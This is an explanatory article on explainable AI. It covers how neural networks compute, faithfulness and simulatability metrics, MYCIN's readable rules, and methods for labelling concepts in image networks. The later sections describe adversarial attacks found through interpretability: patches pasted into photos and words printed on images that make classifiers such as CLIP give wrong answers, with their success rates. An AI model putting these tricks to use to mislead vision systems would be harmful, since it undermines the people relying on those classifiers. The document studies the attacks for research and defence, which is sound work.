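# Explainable AI and prediction: what readable internal representations let people anticipate about a system's behaviour

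## What it means to foresee a system's behaviour from its internals

Explainable AI is research on methods that help people understand how an AI system arrives at its outputs. Much of its appeal is that a doctor, bank or regulator who understands a system should be able to predict what it will do and where it will go wrong. The idea goes back at least to the rule-based programs of the 1970s, and the US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called "explainable AI" from 2017 to 2021. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have made the need more pressing. Even developers often find it difficult to predict how such models will behave, according to a February 2026 international safety report quoted in Computer Weekly (2026).

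The difficulty comes from how engineers build these systems. A programmer writes an ordinary program line by line and can usually say what each line is for. A neural network, the kind of system behind nearly all current AI, gets its abilities from training on examples. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers only need to design the training process, and that in almost all cases they don't understand the mechanisms it produces.

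### How a network turns an input into an output

A neural network computes its output in layers of units, called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A common choice of function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The function's output is the neuron's activation for that input. The activations of a layer form a vector, a list of numbers that the next layer takes as its input, and the last layer produces the network's output.

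A toy network for loan decisions has two inputs, income and debts (in tens of thousands), and two neurons. Neuron A computes income minus debts, and neuron B computes twice the debts minus income. If a neuron's result is negative, it outputs 0. The network subtracts B's output from A's, and the bank lends if the answer is above zero. For an applicant with an income of 4 and debts of 1, A outputs 3 and B outputs 0 because its result is −2. The network's output is 3, so the bank lends. If the debts are 3 instead, A outputs 1 and B outputs 2, so the network's output is −1 and the bank refuses. A language model does the same sort of arithmetic with many layers and thousands of neurons in each. It takes in text split into small pieces and outputs a score for every piece that could come next.

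A network's weights start out random and are set by training. For each example, an algorithm compares the network's output with the right answer, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. After many rounds, the outputs are good. But training scores only the output, so it doesn't reward a neuron for representing something people have a word for.

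One might label neuron A in the toy network "money left over", but a trained network comes with no such labels, and even a neuron's place in its layer is arbitrary. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the algebra. A layer's contribution to the output is a sum, Σ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), where x is the input, wⱼ and bⱼ are the weights and constant going into neuron j, σ is the fixed function and aⱼ is the weight going out. Shuffling the neurons, each with its own weights, does not change the sum. With a function like the one above, the size of an activation is also arbitrary. If we multiply A's incoming weights by ten and divide its outgoing weight by ten, A's activation for the first applicant becomes 30 instead of 3, but every lending decision stays the same.

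A network that treats indebted applicants differently must contain some pattern of numbers that varies with debt. A pattern that stands for something about the input or the task is called an internal representation. It may sit in one neuron or spread over many. It may also track something other than what people assume. For example, Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them.

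### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

One way to avoid the problem of missing labels is to use a model that doesn't need them. *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, a section of Molnar's textbook, gives short decision trees and sparse linear models (weighted sums of a few inputs) as the standard examples. A tree for loans might refuse anyone whose debts exceed half their income, refuse anyone else who missed a payment this year, and lend to the rest. Anyone can work out by hand what it will decide for a new applicant. The explanation of such a model is an exact representation of its logic (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*), whereas an explanation made afterwards is an approximation and may not match how the model reached its decision. Because of this difference, Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for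 High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people in criminal justice or healthcare should build interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones.

Even models designed to be readable vary in how readable they are. A person working by hand can use a decision tree with four branches, but not one with four thousand. For many tasks, such as holding a conversation, people use large networks, so explanation has to come after training.

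*Methods Overview*, from the same textbook, divides these after-the-fact ("post hoc") methods into local ones, which deal with a single output, and global ones, which deal with a whole dataset. Some methods use only the network's inputs and outputs. LIME, for instance, varies an input many times, records the outputs and fits a simple weighted sum to them. Mechanistic interpretability, which Sharkey and colleagues review, studies the network's weights and activations. Its researchers either split a network into parts and try to find out what each part does, or start from a concept and look for the part that corresponds to it.

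An explanation made after a model's decision can be wrong about the model without readers noticing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, therefore separate plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. If engineers train a second program on explanations that people wrote and have it explain each decision, its explanations will sound reasonable, but nothing will tie them to the calculation that produced the decision. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds utility as a separate quality, which is whether an explanation helps users achieve their goals.

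Papers differ on how faithfulness relates to prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) links the two, holding that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) treats them as separable, with an example from genetics. Red hair is associated with an unusual tolerance of painkillers, so hair colour can help predict a patient's response even though nobody thinks the hair causes it. A pattern inside a network could likewise be a good predictor of some behaviour without causing it.

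### Explaining, detecting and predicting

People want explanation, detection and prediction from a readable system, and easily confuse the three. A customer turned down by a bank's model wants an explanation of what in the application led to that answer. The calculation is over, and engineers can go through every number in it. A security team monitoring the model wants to detect, while it is processing a request, whether its activations contain a pattern that accompanies fraud. Prediction concerns calculations that have not happened yet, on applications that nobody has submitted. Sharkey and colleagues regard prediction as harder than monitoring, and also as more desirable. It is harder because a monitor only has to read activations the model has already produced, while a forecast has to hold for activations that no one has seen.

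Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, draw similar distinctions and set a standard for each use. A claim about the network's internals must be falsifiable if it is used to repair a known failure, reproducible if it is used to detect a faulty mechanism behind an acceptable output, and predictive if it is used to anticipate failures. Their example of detection is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and picks the masculine "el doctor". The translation is acceptable, but the model may have assumed the doctor was a man because of the profession. If all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors, a neuron whose activation determines the choice of "el" could be labelled "doctor" or "man", and both labels would fit every sentence in the data. Only a new kind of sentence, such as one about a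 man who is not a doctor, can distinguish between them. Choosing a label for the neuron therefore involves predicting how it will respond to future inputs.

One reason to predict a complex system's behaviour from its internals is that the system can't be tested on everything. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that for complex tasks nobody can list every scenario in which a system may fail. Even tiny inputs can have too many possible values to test. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, consider black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels. There are 2¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 10³⁰, and a computer that checked a billion every second would need some 40 trillion years to check them all.

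### Four kinds of prediction

The narrowest prediction is of a system's output on one new input, such as whether a spam filter will put a particular invoice in the junk folder. Anyone with a copy of the filter could run it to find out, so a correct prediction is valuable mainly as evidence that the person who made it understands the filter.

It is more useful to know which kinds of input a system fails on. Someone who discovers that a fish classifier relies on the fingers of people holding the fish can expect it to have trouble with fish in open water, even before collecting any underwater photographs. This prediction covers a whole class of cases, so testers know where to look.

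Foreseeing behaviour can also mean predicting what a system will do in situations unlike any its developers tested, such as when a driver-assistance system tested only on dry roads is used in snow. Researchers call such inputs "out of distribution". Li and colleagues studied a small version of this problem, in which a network learns to judge whether strings of brackets are acceptable. Two rules fit the training examples. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones. The training examples and ordinary tests contain only strings on which the rules agree, such as "(())", which passes both, and "(()", which fails both. A perfect score therefore doesn't show which rule a network has learned. Testing it on "))((" would, because that string passes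 only the counting rule. Predicting the result without such a test would require finding evidence of the learned rule inside the network.

The remaining kind of prediction concerns the effect of further training. For example, a shop might further train a general-purpose chatbot on its own customer letters and want to know in advance whether the bot will still refuse to give out people's addresses. Unlike the other kinds, this prediction has to account for changes in the weights, so the shop needs an accurate account of both the chatbot's current mechanism and how training changes mechanisms.

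### Simulatability: measuring whether an explanation helps

Researchers have a standard measurement for predictions about particular inputs. A model is simulatable to the extent that an observer can predict its outputs, and the value of an explanation is the improvement it brings:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The observer may be a person or another model. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives an example of an explanation that is very easy to simulate, which is that the model refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". If the explanation is true, an observer can immediately predict that the model will refuse a question about bath bombs and answer one about nerve gas. The explanation is excellent because it makes the model's behaviour so easy to predict, even though the policy it describes is a poor one.

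Doshi-Velez and Kim described two forms of the test. In forward simulation, people get an input and an explanation and must give the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they get an input and its output and must say what would have to change for the output to be different. In Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), the experimenter instead alters the input and people predict the model's new output, and most later studies have done the same. Mayne and colleagues give the example of a model that assesses two patients for heart disease and gives them different answers, though they differ only in age. An explanation of the first answer that mentions age would have helped an observer to foresee the second.

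In both forms, people try to predict the model's answer, whether or not it is correct. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) told participants to predict the answer of a "robot" and set aside their own view of the correct one. If a model is right nine times out of ten, a person who knows the subject can predict 90% of its answers without understanding anything about the model. A study therefore needs a baseline without explanations, because a score of 90% with them means little on its own. Hase and Bansal also chose cases where the model was wrong as often as it was right, so someone who always guessed the correct answer would match the model only half the time. In the forward test, they kept the cases that people studied with explanations separate from the test cases, since a LIME explanation includes the model's predicted output and would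 give the answer away.

The arithmetic is simple, and it is unkind to small studies. Suppose that one group of people predicts a model's answers on 100 new cases without an explanation and gets 70 right, while another group has the explanation and gets 78 right out of 100. The gain is 8 points. Its standard error, the typical size of the fluctuation that chance alone would produce, is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 100 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 100) ≈ 0.062,

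or about 6 points. The gain is therefore only 1.3 standard errors from zero, and the usual 95% range runs from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 20. The study cannot tell the gain from chance. With about 240 cases per group the standard error falls to 4 points, and the same gain would stand at two standard errors, the customary threshold. Even that is not generous. If the true gain is 8 points, roughly half of all studies of that size will land below the threshold by bad luck; to catch it four times out of five takes about 470 cases per group.

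This calculation also assumes that the predictions are independent. But one person makes many of them, and a person who misreads the explanation will get a whole run wrong. Hase and Bansal allowed for this by resampling both people and cases when they estimated their margins of error. With about 180 to 320 responses per method and type of data, the margins were 9 to 13 points on either side.

A gain of 8 points is also a larger share of the possible improvement when accuracy starts at 90%, which leaves 10 points to gain, than when it starts at 70%, which leaves 30. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the possible improvement, so a rise from 70% to 78% scores 8/30, or about 0.27. A score of 1 means that the explanation made prediction perfect, 0 that it made no difference, and a negative score that it made people's predictions less accurate.

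The choice of test cases also affects the result. Mayne and colleagues repeat an example from earlier work, in which a model judges a hummingbird heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. An observer may understand the model's reasoning completely and still fail to predict the answer, because it depends on the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill. If the follow-up question is too close to the original, people can do well by repeating the first answer. A gain on ordinary cases also doesn't show that an explanation helps people predict behaviour in unusual conditions, such as snow on the road, unless the test includes those conditions.

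## Expert systems that could show their rules, 1970s and 1980s

An expert system is a program that solves problems in a narrow field using knowledge from specialists. In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers often wrote that knowledge as if-then rules, which people could read directly. Expert systems are therefore a good first test of whether readable internal representations make a system's behaviour predictable.

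The best-known example is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford began developing in 1972. It helped doctors identify the bacteria causing blood infections, and later meningitis, and choose antibiotics. The program had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978, according to Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System*.

### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives a typical rule, Rule 37, as an example. If a bacterium is rod-shaped, is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and can grow with or without oxygen, and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, then there is strong evidence (0.8) that the bacterium belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*.

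MYCIN applied its rules by backward chaining, starting from a goal and working back to the facts that would settle it. If the goal is to identify the bacterium, the program looks up the rules for inferring identity and tries them one at a time. One of them, Rule 3, requires the bacterium's family, so finding the family becomes a new goal. Rule 37 is for inferring the family, so the program checks its conditions. The program already has the stain, shape and oxygen requirements, but no rule can establish where the patient caught the infection, so it prompts the doctor for this. If the answer is "not in hospital", Rule 37 succeeds, and the program returns to Rule 3 with a likely family.

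The 0.8 in Rule 37 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how far the evidence should raise or lower belief in the conclusion. When two rules support the same conclusion with factors X and Y, MYCIN combines them as X + Y − XY. With factors of 0.6 and 0.5, the result is

0.6 + 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8.

The first rule takes belief 60% of the way to certainty, and the second covers half of the remaining 40%. If a rule's conditions are uncertain, the program multiplies the rule's factor by that of its least certain condition. A rule with a factor of 0.8 whose least certain condition is at 0.5 contributes 0.4. A condition at 0.2 or below counts as not met.

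### WHY and HOW

A doctor who didn't see the point of a question from MYCIN could type WHY instead of answering it. If the question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, MYCIN printed Rule 37 and its goal, to find the bacterium's family, and separated the conditions it had already established from the one still open. A second WHY brought up Rule 3 and the goal of identifying the bacterium. Typing HOW and the number of a condition worked in the other direction, printing the rule that had established the condition. For the stain, which the doctor had entered, the program printed "You said so" and the number of the question.

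Doctors could also ask about conclusions that MYCIN had not drawn. In an example from Scott and colleagues, a user asks why the program ruled out streptococcus. Only Rule 33 could have identified the bacterium as streptococcus, and it requires a round bacterium, but this one was a rod.

These explanations were faithful, since the program printed the same rules it had applied. *Explanation as a Topic* reports a survey of 200 physicians in which good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for a medical consultation system. However, the survey doesn't show whether explanations help physicians predict a program's answers.

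In principle, a trace (the printed chain of rules) supports some predictions. With Rule 37 on the screen, a doctor can tell that the rule will fail if the answer is "in hospital". Predicting the final diagnosis takes more work, because other rules may also bear on the bacterium's family. The doctor would have to find all the relevant rules, check their conditions and combine the certainty factors by hand. This would give exactly the program's answer, but slowly. Clancey reports in *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* that about a fifth of MYCIN's 450 or so rules typically reached a conclusion in a single case, so there would be about 90 rules to combine, besides the hundreds that failed.

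### Why rules interacted in unexpected ways

It was harder still to predict what would happen after someone added a rule. MYCIN's developers wanted each rule to be a separate piece of knowledge, so that experts could add one without studying the rest, but certainty factors made the effect of one rule depend on others. Suppose two rules each contribute 0.1 in favour of a fungal infection. Together they give 0.19, which is below the threshold of 0.2, so any rule that has a fungal infection among its conditions fails. If a doctor adds a third rule with the same weight, the total rises to 0.27 and those rules can apply.

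*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reproduces emails from February 1976 in which the developers discussed their worries about a set of meningitis rules with many small factors. Jan Aikins wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a rule without hurting the system's performance. William Clancey, then a student on the project, objected that some combinations of these rules might make no medical sense, even if each rule did on its own.

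An early version of MYCIN's arithmetic occasionally led it to wrong conclusions. The program added up the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted one total from the other. Eight or nine favourable rules could bring the support to 0.999, but a single contrary rule at 0.8 would reduce the result to 0.199, just under the threshold. The developers changed the formula so that the same evidence gave 0.99.

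Even so, MYCIN's advice was fairly stable. In 1979 Clancey and a colleague, Greg Cooper, rounded all the certainty factors to coarser scales and reran ten meningitis cases. When they allowed only four values from zero to certainty (0, 0.333, 0.666 and 1), the list of suspected bacteria changed in five cases, but the recommended treatment changed in only one, probably because one drug often works against many bacteria. Advice may be less stable in other fields, and the experiment changed only the weights of existing rules, so it didn't test the effect of adding new ones.

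Heckerman (2016), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, traces the interactions to a difference between logical and uncertain rules. If two lines are parallel, they don't meet, whatever else is true. But a burglar alarm is weaker evidence of a burglary if something else could have set it off. Suppose one rule leads from an alarm to a burglary with a factor of 0.99, and another from an earthquake to an alarm with a factor of 0.95. When the radio reports an earthquake, a program like MYCIN chains the two rules and raises its belief in a burglary by 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94. It should lower that belief instead, since the earthquake would explain the alarm.

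Adding a rule that treats earthquakes as evidence against burglary doesn't solve the problem, because it would also apply when nobody has reported an alarm. To get every case right, the author would need a rule for each combination of observations, which is 8 rules for three yes-or-no observations and 1,024 for ten. Each of the two original rules is easy to read and sensible by itself, so someone who checks them one at a time will not notice the error.

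### What the rules left out

Clancey discovered another problem when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. His tutoring program, GUIDON, gave a student a case to solve, compared the student's questions and conclusions with MYCIN's, and discussed the rules that applied. The rules were not enough to teach from, though they should have been if they contained what the experts knew. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, Clancey explains why they fell short.

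One of MYCIN's rules was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, because the drug settles in developing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN had no record of this reason because it could apply the rule without it. A student who read the rule could predict what MYCIN would do for a seven-year-old, but wouldn't know when a doctor should break the rule. If the infection might kill the child, saving the teeth may matter less than giving the drug.

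The rules also did not state MYCIN's strategy for reaching a diagnosis. Rule 535, which links alcoholism to certain kinds of meningitis, requires that the patient has meningitis, that the meningitis is bacterial, and that the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic. Because MYCIN checked conditions in order, it established the general type of illness before it considered particular causes. This reasonable plan existed only in the order of the conditions, so WHY could not print it. The age condition was there to stop the program from asking whether children were alcoholics, but nothing in the rule distinguished this purpose from that of the other conditions.

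Sometimes there was no plan behind the order of MYCIN's questions. MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in the order in which people had entered them. If a student asked why a question about alcohol came before one about steroids, the correct answer was that the alcohol rule was number 535 and the steroid rule was number 543.

A correct trace therefore didn't teach students how to diagnose an infection. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they themselves followed, even the physicians very often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively.

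The missing reasons also help explain why expert systems were brittle, working well on the cases they were built for but sometimes failing badly on others. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) write in *Expert Systems* that these programs often owed their success to a narrow focus, and that they generally had less breadth and flexibility than human experts. Clancey gives the example of a fungus, *Coccidioides*, that people normally caught in California's San Joaquin Valley. One year, unusual winds carried it to the San Francisco Bay Area, where it caused meningitis in patients who had not been to the valley. A doctor who understands how the fungus reaches people can make sense of these cases, but a rule that looks for a stay in the valley will miss them.

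Anyone who reads such a rule can predict that it won't apply to a patient who has stayed in San Francisco. But to predict that this will be a mistake, the reader has to know about the fungus and the wind, and neither is in the program. Similarly, anyone can see that Rule 535 won't apply to a 16-year-old who drinks heavily, but only someone with medical knowledge can judge whether that matters. Readable rules let people work out what MYCIN would do with an unusual patient, but were much less help in finding the patients it would get wrong.

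### Keeping the reasons: NEOMYCIN and XPLAIN

Clancey responded by rebuilding MYCIN's knowledge in a new system, NEOMYCIN, which stored medical facts separately from the strategy for using them. The strategy consisted of rules about which rules to use, and it did not mention any particular disease. One rule was to pursue the unusual causes of an illness after considering the common ones. For bacterial meningitis, the program looked up the unusual causes and found a group of gram-negative bacteria that tend to infect people with weakened defences. A low white blood cell count would be relevant, but the program first asked the broader question of whether the patient's defences were weak, as a physician would.

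The plan was now explicit, so an explanation could include it. A student who understood the plan should also have been able to anticipate the program's questions about an unfamiliar disease. That would have been hard to do from the order in which people had typed in MYCIN's rules.

The rebuilding took many hours of discussion with the original authors to work out what each part of a rule was for. Even then, some of the strategy remained implicit, including why some of the strategy rules were in the order they were. In the 1970s, Clancey and his colleagues thought of a rule's justification as objective evidence that the rule was correct. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, instead calls justifications after-the-fact accounts of a design, which help people interpret and improve a rule but don't prove it right.

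At MIT, William Swartout tried to record the reasons for a program's steps as the program was written. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, he argues that a trace can describe what a program did but usually can't justify it, because programmers need the justification only while writing the code and leave it out of the program. The system he presents in *XPLAIN* (1983) therefore generated the program itself. It started with a general goal and a store of medical facts and principles, split the goal into smaller steps until it had working code, and kept a record of how each step followed from the one before, which it drew on for its explanations.

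Swartout tried this on a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. The program reduced the dose if a patient had too much calcium in the blood. An ordinary trace would show only the reduction. XPLAIN could add that calcium and digitalis both make the heart more likely to produce spontaneous beats, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm. A doctor who knew this could also expect the program to be cautious about other conditions that have the same effect on the heart, provided its store of facts included them.

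NEOMYCIN and XPLAIN could give better explanations than MYCIN because people had written down more of what they knew. For many tasks, people cannot do this. They can recognise a dog in a photograph, for example, but cannot list rules that would let a program do the same. On such tasks, models that learned from examples came to perform much better than programs with hand-written rules. But these models have no written rules to show, so a WHY command could list only their unlabelled weights and activations.

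## Finding and building human concepts inside image networks

Engineers can try to supply the missing labels by searching a trained network for neurons, or combinations of neurons, that respond to something people have a word for, such as "wheel" or "stripes". They can also train a network to identify such concepts first and then base its answer on them. Researchers have tried both methods, mainly on image classifiers. In a few cases they used what they found to predict mistakes, and then checked whether the network made them.

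### Labelling neurons by overlap

In 2015, Bolei Zhou and colleagues reported that a network trained to classify scenes, such as kitchens and coasts, contained neurons that detected objects. One responded to table lamps, although the training labels named only scenes. To find them, people had to look through images for each neuron and say what it responded to. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced this human judgement with a measurement.

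Bau and colleagues first merged several image collections into one, Broden, in which people had marked nearly 1,200 concepts, many of them pixel by pixel. The concepts range from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. In the networks they studied, a neuron applies the same weights at every position in an image, so its activations form a grid that shows where in the image it responds.

For each neuron, the method finds the threshold that its activations exceed at only 0.5% of positions in the whole collection. It marks the pixels where the neuron is above this threshold and compares them with the pixels that people marked for each concept:

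score = shared pixels / (neuron's pixels + concept's pixels − shared pixels)

If the score is above 0.04, the neuron counts as a detector for the concept. If several concepts pass, the neuron gets the label with the highest score.

Suppose a neuron responds strongly in regions covering 5,000 pixels, the regions that people marked "wheel" cover 8,000, and 1,000 pixels are in both. Together the regions cover 12,000 pixels, so the score is 1,000/12,000, or about 0.08. That is twice the cutoff, so the neuron is labelled a wheel detector. Yet four-fifths of the area where it responds strongly isn't wheel, and it doesn't respond strongly to seven-eighths of the wheel area. With regions of this size, an overlap of just over 500 pixels would have been enough to pass.

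Some of the mismatch may be harmless, because the grid of activations is much coarser than the image. Even if a neuron responded only to wheels, its active region would spill over their edges. But the score can't distinguish a blurred wheel detector from a neuron that also responds to plates and clocks. The method also ignores the 99.5% of activations below the threshold, which later layers still use in their calculations.

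Bau and colleagues asked human raters to check the automatic labels. For each neuron, raters saw the 15 images that produced its strongest responses and decided whether a phrase described most of the highlighted patches. In the deepest layer tested, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels for the 194 of 256 neurons that people had found interpretable, compared with 91% of the labels written by other people. In the first layer, where neurons respond to simple patterns that Broden has few words for, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels. One neuron in a middle layer had the automatic label "crosswalk" and the human label "horizontal lines". Both fit a picture of a zebra crossing, but only the human label would lead someone to expect a strong response to window blinds.

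The researchers also tested whether single neurons were the right thing to label. They replaced the 256 activations of a layer with 256 random mixtures of them, and adjusted the next layer so that the network's outputs stayed exactly the same. The number of distinct concepts the method found fell by 80%, so training had lined up concepts with individual neurons far more than chance would. Two networks can therefore behave identically while one is much easier to read. DARPA's explainable AI programme helped fund an extended version of this work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017).

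### From labels to predicted mistakes

One word is often a poor description of a neuron. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) therefore searched for formulas that join up to ten concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Network Dissection labelled one neuron in a layer of a scene classifier "bullring", with a score of 0.05. The best longer formula, which included tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds but excluded football fields, scored 0.17. Across the 512 neurons in that layer, the average score rose from 0.059 to 0.099.

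Some improvement was expected, since longer formulas have more freedom to fit the images, and even the improved average is low. The search kept only the ten best formulas at each step, so it could miss the best one overall, as *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, object that these formulas describe only a neuron's highest activations. They divide the activations into several ranges and look for a formula for each.

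Mu and Andreas also inspected a random sample of 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% were polysemantic, meaning they responded to at least some unrelated things. One of the meaningful neurons had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". It responded to vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. Someone who took the formula literally wouldn't expect it to respond to a picture of prison bars.

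The formulas did help predict particular mistakes. In the last step of this network, each neuron adds to or subtracts from the score of each type of scene, so its weights show which scores it raises. Mu and Andreas looked for neurons that raised a score for an odd reason. One neuron that raised the score for "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room", but only in the network they had inspected. Another neuron responded to water that wasn't blue and raised the score for "swimming hole". Turning the water blue changed the answer to "grotto" in this network and several others, which suggests that the pattern came from the training images.

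These examples are hand-picked, and Mu and Andreas give no overall success rate, but they did vary the size and position of the pasted objects. The igloo example worked quite reliably, while an attempt to turn a street into a "fire escape" worked less reliably. Objects that were too small did not change the original answer.

They repeated the exercise on a network that classifies whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. One neuron responded to the word "nobody" in the second sentence and favoured "contradiction". If three women are preparing a meal, it follows that the ladies are cooking, but not that nobody but the ladies is cooking. That may still be true, so the correct answer is "neither". The network answered "contradiction", as the neuron's formula suggested it would.

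In this sentence network, the better a formula described a neuron, the less accurate the network was on inputs that activated that neuron (a correlation of −0.60). In the image network, the correlation was positive, at 0.31. A simple formula about words can't capture how to compare two sentences, so a neuron that closely matches such a formula is probably tracking a shortcut. The formulas therefore helped to identify kinds of input on which the network would do badly, but people had to judge whether each concept was a sensible basis for the answer.

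In 2019, researchers at Google and OpenAI described the activation atlas, a map of combinations of neurons, in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. They recorded about a million activation vectors from an image classifier and placed similar ones near each other on the map. For each small area, they averaged the vectors and generated an image to show what the average represented. They could then compare two classes by plotting which areas contributed more to one than to the other.

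The comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark" showed something like a baseball on the shark's side. The network was apparently using the same detector for a baseball's red stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Carter (2019), who worked on the atlas at Google, called this a shortcut. When the researchers added a small baseball to a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top answer became "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it became "baseball". Other maps suggested that adding a steam locomotive would change the answer from "snorkeller" to "scuba diver", because the network used its locomotive detectors for air tanks, and that adding noodles would change it from "frying pan" to "wok".

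The team then tested ten patches, each on 1,000 images of the class they wanted to disguise. About two in five images changed to the intended class, or one in two if the researchers could choose the best corner and size for the patch. OpenAI gives a rate of 45% for the noodles and up to 93% for some other patches. But the team chose the patches after studying the maps, took the photographs from the network's own training set and tested only one network. They also note that many comparisons don't yield a working patch. The success rate therefore doesn't measure how often a hunch from the atlas would be right. Patches that an algorithm optimises to fool a network work much more reliably, but using them requires no understanding of the network.

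### Neurons that respond to words

OpenAI's CLIP, announced in early 2021, learned to match images from the internet with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons in its image half that respond to a subject in photographs, in drawings and as a written word. One responds to Spider-Man in costume, to comic-book drawings of him and to an image of the word "spider". The researchers sampled 50 neurons from one layer and considered 76% interpretable and another 18% polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

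CLIP has a neuron that responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, which suggests that writing "$$$" on a photograph of a dog will make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. To measure how often such attempts work, Goh and colleagues printed a word at the same eight places on 1,000 photographs, changing about 7% or 8% of the pixels. They counted an attempt as successful if the intended class became the top answer.

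| Written on the photograph | Intended answer | Success rate | How the researchers found the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% | looking through neurons |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% | looking through neurons |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% | looking through neurons |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% | trying out short class names |

Because the researchers selected words that worked, the rates measure how reliable a chosen word is across many photographs, not how often a neuron's label leads to a successful word. Trying out class names also produced effective attacks, without any inspection of neurons. The general idea didn't come from the neurons alone either. The paper's contribution notes credit Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first observing that it was learning to read, and with proposing the attacks once the team found that it used text to classify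 images.

Labels on neurons can also miss an ability completely. OpenAI staff noticed that CLIP could often recognise that their own photographs came from San Francisco, and sometimes even identify the neighbourhood. They searched for a San Francisco neuron and didn't find one, nor a simple combination such as "California" plus "city". They suspect that the information is spread across the activations in some more complicated form. Someone who relied on a list of labelled neurons to predict what CLIP could do would have left this out. (Later work on superposition and sparse autoencoders tries to separate such overlapping representations.)

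Models that combine images and text can still be misled by words in an image, according to Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026). Knowing where a model processes this text helps reduce the problem. *Dyslexify* traces it to a set of attention heads, components that move information between parts of the image, in the later half of CLIP's layers. Switching these heads off improved performance on images with misleading words by up to 22% and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by less than 1%.

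### Testing a concept of one's own

Network Dissection can find only the concepts in its image collection. Testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, lets users define a concept by collecting examples of it. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) present it as a way to test, for instance, how much a network's "zebra" answer depends on stripes.

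The user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network and records the activations at one layer. A simple classifier then learns a boundary between the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the striped examples. Sometimes a few pictures are enough; Kim and colleagues used 30 per concept to confirm that arms matter when a network labels an image "dumbbell", presumably because its training photographs often showed people holding the weights.

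The next step is to move a zebra photograph's activations slightly in the striped direction and see whether the network's zebra score rises. The rate of change is

S = ∇h · v,

where v is the concept vector, with a length of 1, and ∇h lists how fast the zebra score h changes as each activation increases. In a layer with two neurons, suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and ∇h is (2, −1) for a particular photograph. Then S = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. Because S is positive, a little more "stripedness" would make the zebra answer stronger. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. If that is true of 80 out of 100, the score is 0.8. This doesn't mean that stripes account for 80% of the answer, because a photograph counts the same whether S is large or tiny.

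Any set of pictures will produce a direction, even if the pictures have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore learn the vector many times, typically 500, each time with a different batch of random pictures. If the concept is meaningless, the scores should scatter around 0.5, so the researchers keep a concept only if a statistical test shows that its average score differs from 0.5. In one layer, the test removed "dotted" even though it had a high score for zebras.

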